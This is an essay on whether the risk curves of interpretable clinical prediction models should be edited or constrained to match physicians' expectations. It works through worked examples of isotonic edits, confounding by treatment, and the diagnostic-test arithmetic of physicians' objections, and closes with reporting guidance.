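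The model's ROC-AUC was 0.865 before the edits. Wang and colleagues give no score for the edited version, although they planned to adapt it for use in a large hospital and monitor it there. They report that an edit to the pneumonia model, which removed the fall in risk after age 100, lowered accuracy by 0.0004, or two more mistakes among 5,000 patients. The edit affected only 28 of those patients, so it could have changed accuracy by at most 0.0056. The 5,000 patients also came from the training data. An overall score like this can reveal a disastrous accidental edit, but it is a very poor test of whether a small edit was right.

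The sepsis edits are also hard to evaluate because the model learned from whether staff treated a child for sepsis, while the physician edited it according to how dangerous each reading is. If doctors do wait before treating children at 103 to 104°F, the dip correctly described what they do. Removing it may well be safer, since those children could be just as ill, but the edited model's output is then neither a plain forecast of treatment nor an estimate based on confirmed cases of sepsis.

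The choice of editing tool matters too. To make a stretch of curve rise, GAM Changer uses isotonic regression, which finds the rising curve closest to the original, giving more weight to bins with more patients. It merges neighbouring bins that are out of order and gives them their weighted average. The fourth column below shows the result for the invented creatinine curve, and the last column shows the result if a physician instead levels off the curve above 5 mg/dL.

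| Creatinine (mg/dL) | Share of patients | Learned curve | Isotonic regression | Levelled above 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.0 | 30% | −0.40 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| 1.0 to 1.5 | 25% | +0.10 | +0.05 | +0.10 |
| 1.5 to 2.0 | 25% | 0.00 | +0.05 | 0.00 |
| 2.0 to 5.0 | 15% | +0.70 | +0.475 | +0.70 |
| Above 5.0 | 5% | −0.20 | +0.475 | +0.70 |

Both edits remove the fall at the top of the curve. Isotonic regression does this partly by lowering the predicted odds of dying by 20% for patients between 2 and 5, although nobody had questioned that part of the curve. These patients outnumber those above 5 by three to one. Levelling the curve changes only the top interval, but it raises the average by 0.045, so the developer has to recentre the curve or accept slightly higher predictions overall.

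### Passing by construction

A team can't use a shape it imposed as evidence that the model is right. A curve that the software forces to rise will rise whatever the records contain, so showing it to a physician tests only whether the software worked. Choosing among models by the shape of their curves creates the same problem less visibly. One of seven data scientists whom Wang and colleagues interviewed trained several versions of a model and chose ones that were accurate and had the expected trends. If developers who do this report only that the curves match expert knowledge, readers can't tell whether the match came from the data or from the selection.

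A model can also satisfy every constraint and still be absurd. One of the constrained dementia lists classified anyone with more than 17 years of education as normal, even if they had failed its questions about recalling an address and saying the months backwards. This satisfied the constraint that education should count towards being normal.

A more serious worry is that a fault can survive in another input. Suppose that patients with very high creatinine also have very high urea, and that dialysis keeps their recorded risk at only 0.2 log-odds above average. The curves might then have these heights for such a patient:

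| Version of the model | Creatinine | Urea | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Retrained, creatinine curve not allowed to fall | 0 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Creatinine curve edited by hand | 0 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

The retrained model has two curves that a physician would accept, but it predicts the same low risk as before because the urea curve now includes the effect of dialysis. This is one way a constraint can leave ROC-AUC unchanged. The constraint also makes the problem harder to find, because no curve looks wrong any more.

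Editing a curve by hand changes the prediction because the other curves stay the same. However, it removes only the part of the fault in that curve. For example, setting the asthma effect in the pneumonia model to zero leaves the similar effect of chronic lung disease in place.

Chang and colleagues describe the same danger in the data on reoffending. An ordinary EBM showed differences by race, but a version that concentrates on the strongest inputs showed almost none, although it was about as accurate. They argue that correlated inputs had picked up the effect, so users of the second model would not know it was there. Deleting race from the ordinary EBM isn't a safe remedy either, because it raised the loss by only 0.1% overall but by 6% for Asian defendants. The 6% figure is uncertain because there were just 31 of them, but an overall score can hide harm to a small group.

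When a user selects part of a curve, GAM Changer ranks the other inputs by how much the affected patients differ from everyone else on them. For the edit to the age curve above 100, gender ranked near the top because most people who live that long are women. A team could use this ranking to find the curves most likely to contain the rest of a fault.

### Agreement as a design requirement

Even if developers accept all of this, they can have good reasons to impose a shape. They can treat agreement with medical knowledge as a requirement, much as a manufacturer builds a maximum dose into an infusion pump. The limit makes the pump safer, though it isn't evidence about patients. Two of the data scientists whom Wang and colleagues interviewed have such a requirement. Lenders have to explain their decisions to loan applicants, so they remove patterns that would make no sense in an explanation.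 A hospital could likewise require that predicted risk never falls as a child's fever rises above 104°F. If the data leave the shape underspecified, meeting the requirement reduces accuracy very little.

A team can measure how much accuracy the constraint takes away by training the model with and without it and comparing the two on new patients, both overall and in the range where the curves differ. A clear loss, like the one from the reversed constraints, means the records contradict the requirement. The physicians may have been wrong, or the records may reflect treatment that the hospital can't assume patients will get when it uses the model. In the asthma case, a hospital should accept such a loss in a model used to decide whom to admit, but not in a forecast of deaths under its usual care.

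Requirements also need an audit trail. One data scientist worried that with a tool like GAM Changer, "Anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want". GAM Changer saves every edit with a time and a note and can restore earlier versions. Keeping the original curve next to the edited one would let later reviewers see what the data had produced. A practical advantage of constraints is that developers can reapply them whenever they retrain the model. A hand edit is made for one set of curves, so someone has to reconsider it each time.

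Physicians' expectations can still test a constrained model if the team keeps some of them out of the training. For example, the team could record that the urea curve should rise, then constrain only the creatinine curve. If the urea curve falls after retraining, the fault has probably moved there. Checking only the direction would miss the change from +0.5 to +0.2 in the example above, so the team should also compare every curve before and after adding the constraint, starting with the inputs most closely related to the constrained one.

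## How much an agreement or a disagreement proves

Doctors judge a blood test by how often it comes back positive in people who have the disease and in people who don't. The comparison of risk curves with medical knowledge can be judged the same way, by how often physicians object to curves that have a fault and to curves that don't.

Here, a curve is faulty if relying on it would mislead the hospital in the decision it has to make. The asthma curve in the pneumonia model is therefore faulty for deciding whom to admit, but sound for forecasting deaths under the hospital's usual care.

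### The arithmetic of an objection

Sensitivity is the share of faulty curves that physicians flag, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound curves they flag. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged curves that are faulty, and the negative predictive value is the share of unflagged curves that are sound. Sensitivity and the false-alarm rate describe the physicians' judgement, but a hospital deciding about a particular curve needs the predictive values, which also depend on how common faults are.

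Suppose that 10% of curves are faulty and that physicians flag 60% of the faulty ones and 20% of the sound ones. For 1,000 curves, these invented rates give:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Sound | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| All | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |

Of the 240 flagged curves, 60 (25%) are faulty, so most flags are false alarms, even though physicians are three times as likely to flag a faulty curve as a sound one. Of the 760 unflagged curves, 40 (about 5%) are faulty.

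The same result follows from the odds of a fault, which start at 1 to 9:

odds after a flag = odds before × sensitivity / false-alarm rate

odds after a pass = odds before × (1 − sensitivity) / (1 − false-alarm rate)

An objection multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.2 = 3, and a pass multiplies them by 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. With these rates, an objection is stronger evidence than an agreement. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

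| Assumption | Chance that a flagged curve is faulty | Chance that an unflagged curve is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 25% | 5.3% |
| Only 2% of curves are faulty | 5.8% | 1.0% |
| 30% of curves are faulty | 56% | 18% |
| Physicians flag 90% of faulty curves | 33% | 1.4% |
| Physicians flag 5% of sound curves | 57% | 4.5% |
| Physicians flag 20% of both kinds | 10% | 10% |

Fewer false alarms make an objection more informative, which matters most if a team plans to delete every flagged curve. Higher sensitivity mostly makes a pass more informative, so it matters more when the team plans to trust every curve that passes.

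Small error rates also add up over a whole model. In a model with 40 curves, four would be faulty on average. The physicians would catch 2.4 of them, miss 1.6 and object to 7.2 sound curves. Even if they accepted all 40, the chance that every curve was sound would be 0.947⁴⁰, or about 11.5%, assuming faults occur independently.

### Which of these numbers are known

Physicians' sensitivity to faults in risk curves is unknown. In the closest experiments with planted errors, the judges were data scientists, online workers or a language model. *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023), a philosophical paper on readable models in medicine, cites research in which people struggled to notice glitches even in quite simple models because they had too much information to take in. This research is a reason to doubt that physicians' sensitivity is close to 100%.

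The false-alarm rate is also unknown, because measuring it requires curves that are known to be sound. The Münster team's work on the readmission model provides only the share of plots flagged as contradicting medical knowledge, which was 13 of 85, or 15%. This share mixes three unknowns:

share flagged = (share faulty × sensitivity) + (share sound × false-alarm rate)

If 10% of the plots were faulty, the published numbers are equally consistent with the team having caught 60% of them or 30%. If it caught 60%, its false-alarm rate was about 10%, and 39% of its objections were correct. If it caught 30%, its false-alarm rate was about 14%, and 20% of its objections were correct.

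The experiment with 126 rules comes closest to measuring the positive predictive value of a disagreement, which is the share of disagreements that come from data faults. Of the twelve largest disagreements between clinicians and death rates, three clearly came from data faults and up to five more may have, so the value for these twelve is between 25% and 67%. Smaller disagreements are probably less likely to reveal a fault. The experiment also tested groups of patients instead of curves, and the researchers decided who was wrong after seeing the results.

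### Agreement for the wrong reason

A physician's acceptance of a curve is evidence that the curve is sound only if the physician would have been less likely to accept a faulty one. This condition may not hold even when the physician knows the medicine well.

A curve can have the shape physicians expect for an unrelated reason. In the experiment with 126 rules, for example, the clinicians and the mortality model both relied on the oxygen ratio, but the model used it largely as a sign of intubation. A coma-score curve trained on the same records could also rise as consciousness falls, and so pass a check of its direction, while understating the danger for patients who really are unconscious.

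Physicians' own decisions can also produce the pattern they expect. Suppose 20% of patients with some illness die if they get intensive care and 40% die if they don't, regardless of age. Physicians believe older patients rarely benefit, so they give intensive care to 90% of younger patients but only 30% of older ones.

| Patients | Share given intensive care | Recorded death rate | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
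| Younger | 90% | 22% | −1.27 |
| Older | 30% | 34% | −0.66 |

In this example, the model learns that being older adds 0.6 to the log-odds of dying. Age makes no difference among patients who get the same care. It looks dangerous because older patients get less treatment, which is the reverse of the asthma problem. Physicians expected the rise, so they accept it, and nobody has a reason to look further.

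Rajput, Kaltoft and Dowie (2022), in *The Causal Plausibility Decision in Healthcare*, raise the related concern that medical records reflect the preferences behind earlier treatment decisions, including the trade-offs that guideline committees thought appropriate. They suspect this distorts results more than many factors researchers routinely adjust for. The problem is especially direct when the outcome is itself a decision, as in the model that predicted whether staff would treat a child for sepsis. If doctors start treatment at a certain temperature, the curve will jump there, and the same doctors will find the jump sensible.

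Adding judges helps only if they can make different mistakes. If three physicians with the error rates in the first example judge a curve independently and all accept it, the chance that it is faulty falls from 10% to 1.4%. If all three learned the same rule from the same textbook and always give the same verdict, it falls only to 5.3%, as with one physician. Real physicians will be somewhere in between. A team can get closer to independence by including people from other hospitals and professions, such as a nurse who knows how staff take the measurement.

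### What makes an explanation convincing

People may also accept a pattern because it is presented convincingly. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019), in *On cognitive preferences and the plausibility of rule-based models*, distinguish justifiability from plausibility. A model is more justifiable than another if it violates fewer constraints from the user's prior knowledge, and more plausible if the user is more likely to accept it. They call plausibility "inherently subjective". Checking a curve against a written expectation tests whether it is justifiable, while asking a physician whether to keep the curve, as the 2020 Münster questionnaire did, measures whether it is plausible.

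Users who rated rules about which cities have a high quality of living gave high ratings to a rule that picked out cities that had hosted the summer Olympics. They gave low ratings to one that required at least one music recording made in the city and at least 22 companies or organisations. Both rules separated the cities well, and neither conflicts with what people know about cities.

Fürnkranz and colleagues then ran experiments on what makes a rule plausible. They showed people pairs of rules, one short and one long, about poisonous mushrooms, traffic deaths, cities and films. The rules in each pair applied to similar numbers of cases. The researchers chose topics that participants could understand but not judge reliably, so participants had to rely on common sense. Nearly 3,000 judgements from 390 people across the whole series of experiments showed no sign of a general preference for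 shorter rules, and people preferred longer rules on two of the four topics. The researchers relate this to the conjunction fallacy, in which people consider a detailed description more probable than a general one that includes it.

These participants were online workers paid seven cents per judgement, and they judged rules instead of curves. Physicians know far more about blood pressure than the workers knew about traffic deaths in foreign countries. But a physician judging a curve for the spread of a blood value over three days may have little more than common sense to rely on.

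### Explanations after the fact

Rajput and colleagues describe a case in which researchers offered a causal explanation after finding a result. A review of ten studies, covering 3.8 million people, found that dog owners had a 24% lower risk of death than people without dogs. The original analysis had not adjusted for other differences between the groups, and critics objected. The researchers replied with adjusted analyses and a biological rationale. They pointed out that owning a dog increases exercise and lowers blood pressure, and that gazing at a dog sets off a hormonal response like the one between mothers and infants.

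The adjusted analyses are a real test of the association, because they could have made it disappear. The biological rationale is weaker evidence, because if dog owners had died more often, someone could have explained that too by pointing to falls, bites and infections. Physicians looking at a risk curve could likewise find an explanation for the opposite curve, as the Münster team noticed in its own discussions.

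The diagnostic-test analysis shows how this habit weakens the review. Suppose the physicians in the first example talk themselves out of half their objections, whether or not the objections are right. Sensitivity falls from 60% to 30%, and the false-alarm rate from 20% to 10%. A flagged curve is still faulty 25% of the time, because the ratio of the two rates has not changed. But the chance that an unflagged curve is faulty rises from 5.3% to 8%, close to the 10% the team started with. The review now catches 30 of the 100 faulty curves instead of 60, and the team could not detect this loss by examining the remaining objections.

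Recording physicians' expectations before they see the curves prevents much of this. A team can also measure how readily physicians explain whatever curve they are shown, by showing some the real curve and others its mirror image and asking each group to explain what it sees. If both groups explain their version equally often and with equal confidence, the explanations are no evidence for either shape. According to 1986 work by the psychologists Einhorn and Hogarth, which Rajput and colleagues quote, a good causal explanation has few plausible alternatives. A physician who proposes that dialysis explains a dip in the curve should therefore list what else could explain it, and the team can then look for data that would distinguish between the explanations.

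People are also poor at reporting how they reached a judgement. Rajput and colleagues quote the AI researcher Geoff Hinton, who said that asking people to explain a decision means "forcing them to make up a story". They find it inconsistent that clinicians demand explanations from AI when nobody demands the same of clinical judgement. A physician's objection to a curve may therefore be right even if the stated reason is wrong. In the extubation study, the clinicians who disputed the ventilator rule had probably misunderstood it, but the rule turned out to be unstable. The team should therefore investigate the part of the curve the physician objects to, as well as the reason given.

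### The case for asking physicians

The best argument for the test is that physicians know things about cause and effect that the records don't contain. For example, they know that asthma narrows the airways and that a patient sent home will not get intensive care.

Testing on held-back patients can't replace physicians' knowledge, because those patients' records share the faults of the training data. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, warns that such tests almost always overstate how well a model will do in practice, and treats testing in new settings as the minimum. It gives the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals used. At a large academic centre, the model had a ROC-AUC of 0.63 and missed two thirds of patients with sepsis.

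Testing at another hospital would catch a failure like that one, but it could miss a fault that comes from standard practice, such as the asthma problem. If the second hospital also sends asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, they will do well there too, and the model will score well. Physicians can notice the fault because part of their knowledge comes from physiology and from patients who went untreated.

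Grote describes a case in which the images themselves were at fault. Many models trained to detect Covid-19 on chest X-rays were highly accurate, but they relied on text markers, image edges and the position of patients' shoulders. Anyone who knows what the disease does to the lungs can see that these are the wrong features. The models were neural networks, so researchers had to find out indirectly which features they used.

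Even if most objections are wrong, the check also helps the team choose which curves to investigate. In the first example, investigating the 24 flagged curves out of every 100 would uncover 6 of the 10 faults, compared with an average of 2.4 if the team picked 24 curves at random. For this purpose, physicians only need to be better than chance at spotting faults, because the investigation then separates faults from false alarms.

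### The case against

Some philosophers think how a model works matters much less than how well it performs. Grote calls this view reliabilism and traces it to Alex John London. Doctors prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody understands if trials show they work. London argues that causal explanations of a model's output are often misleading because medical knowledge is incomplete. He thinks hospitals should test models as they test drugs, preferably in randomised trials. Evidence-based medicine ranks expert opinion as the weakest kind of evidence, so on this view a physician's opinion of a curve should count for little once a good trial exists.

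Grote replies that trial results transfer less well for a model than for a drug. A drug that works in one hospital will often work in the next, but a model can fail at another hospital in the same city if the patients or equipment differ. An eye-disease model that had outperformed specialists during training could not grade many images taken in Thailand because the lighting was poor. Grote also argues that London's approach leaves clinicians with little to do except defer to the model, and that good average performance doesn't guarantee a reliable prediction for an individual patient.

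This reply is persuasive about the limits of trials but doesn't show that physicians can make up for them. Grote concedes that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work in new settings, and that incomplete medical knowledge can make it hard to tell a spurious pattern from a real one that doctors have missed. The two positions are easier to reconcile in practice than in theory. A trial of the pneumonia model could have revealed the asthma problem, but only by sending asthmatic patients home, whereas physicians could find it on a plot beforehand. Grote discusses another reliabilist account, by Juan Manuel Durán and Karin Jongsma, which gives four grounds for trusting a model: expert knowledge, validation, robustness checks and a record of past use.

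A more damaging objection is that the test works against discoveries. Rajput and colleagues point to the finding that antibiotics can treat stomach ulcers, which the medical profession resisted. A model that had picked up such a pattern before doctors accepted it would have failed a comparison with their knowledge. The overall false-alarm rate hides this problem. Suppose that 20 of the 900 sound curves in the first example show something true that medicine doesn't yet know:

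| Curves | Number | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Sound and familiar | 880 | 162 | 18% |
| Sound and new | 20 | 18 | 90% |

Physicians still flag 180 of the 900 sound curves, or 20%. They flag discoveries more often than faults, because discoveries contradict medical knowledge by definition. A team that deletes every flagged curve therefore loses nearly all the discoveries. The team also keeps the curves that repeat physicians' mistakes, such as the age curve in the earlier example, so the finished model looks like further support for those mistakes.

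How much this matters depends on how common discoveries are. Few of the relationships that a language model listed as unexpected in Liu and Yang's stroke models held up in later patients, and some of those that did may already have been familiar to specialists. A hospital that removes an odd curve is therefore unlikely to lose a real discovery. Grote's distinction between discovery and implementation offers a partial solution, in which researchers explore unrestricted models for new patterns while hospitals use simpler ones that leave out what nobody has confirmed. Predictions may be worse in the meantime, and someone has to follow up the patterns that the hospital rejects.

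### Who sets the threshold

Rajput and colleagues argue that calling a cause plausible always means trading one kind of error against another. A stricter threshold accepts fewer false causes but rejects more real ones. Science can't determine the right threshold, because it depends on how bad each error would be, and a researcher seeking the truth will weigh the errors differently from a patient who has to choose now.

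The same reasoning applies to removing a curve. Let p be the chance that the curve is faulty, K the harm from keeping a faulty curve, and R the harm from removing a sound one. Removal is the better choice if

p × K > (1 − p) × R

If p is 25%, a team should remove the curve only if keeping a faulty one is more than three times as harmful as removing a sound one. That could easily be the case for a model used to decide which patients go home, but it may not be for one used to forecast demand for beds. Physicians may therefore agree about the medicine but disagree about removing the curve only because they weigh the two harms differently. If a reasonable amount of work would show whether the curve is faulty, the team should usually do that work before deciding.

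Rajput and colleagues want each patient to set the threshold, and they object when experts exclude an option before the patient hears of it. This makes sense for a decision like getting a dog. A hospital's risk model is harder to adapt to each patient because all patients share the same curves, so the hospital has to choose one threshold for each use and should be open about whose preferences that threshold reflects. Rajput and colleagues also say little about confounding, on the grounds that AI researchers always try to deal with it. The asthma curve shows why trying is not enough. A patient with asthma who was given the model's low risk estimate as the best available evidence would be free to choose, but would be relying on a risk that applies only to people in intensive care.

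### What reporting and appraisal guidance covers

Current guidance doesn't require developers to compare learned curves with clinical knowledge. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists what researchers should report about a prediction model, in 27 items with 52 parts. It doesn't prescribe how to develop or evaluate a model, and it "is not a quality appraisal tool". For appraisal, it refers readers to a companion tool, since published as *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025). That tool has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it.

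None of those 34 questions concerns whether the learned effects make clinical sense. The closest one is about whether researchers handled continuous and categorical inputs appropriately. The pneumonia model could do well on every question about analysis even with its asthma curve unchanged. The tool's separate ratings of applicability might catch the problem, because the records cover only inpatients and the decision is about whom to admit.

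*TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist (Explanation & Elaboration Light) (2024)* mentions clinical plausibility once, in connection with choosing inputs. Researchers should report whether they left any out before building the model, for example because a link with the outcome seemed clinically implausible. This is the kind of early exclusion that Rajput and colleagues criticise, so reporting it is useful, but it has no bearing on the shape of the curves that the model goes on to learn. Several other items would help someone who wanted to check those shapes:

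| Item | What researchers should report | How it helps |
|---|---|---|
| 6c | Treatments after the prediction that could change the outcome | Suggests where treatment may have bent a curve |
| 11 | Missing values for each input, and how researchers filled them in | Suggests where to look for artefacts |
| 12b | How the model handles each input, including any transformation | Shows which shapes the model could learn |
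| 18c | Where to find the study protocol | Lets readers see expectations recorded in advance |
| 22 | The full model | Lets other people plot the curves |

Older guidance is similarly open-ended. *Guidelines and quality criteria for artificial intelligence-based prediction models in healthcare* (de Hond, Leeuwenberg and colleagues, 2022) reviews 72 guidance documents and reports that interpreting a model may help people detect errors and biases, and that development teams should include medical experts. By contrast, the 2012 recommendations by Eddy and colleagues include face validity.

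If agreement were a condition of quality, developers could meet it by constraining the curves or picking whichever model looks right, and a model that revealed a real but unexpected pattern would be penalized. Requiring researchers to report which curves physicians inspected, what they had expected, which curves they flagged, and what an investigation found would avoid most of these problems. If many teams did this, their reports could be used to estimate the share of flagged curves that are faulty. Estimating sensitivity would still require planting errors or investigating a random sample of the curves that pass.
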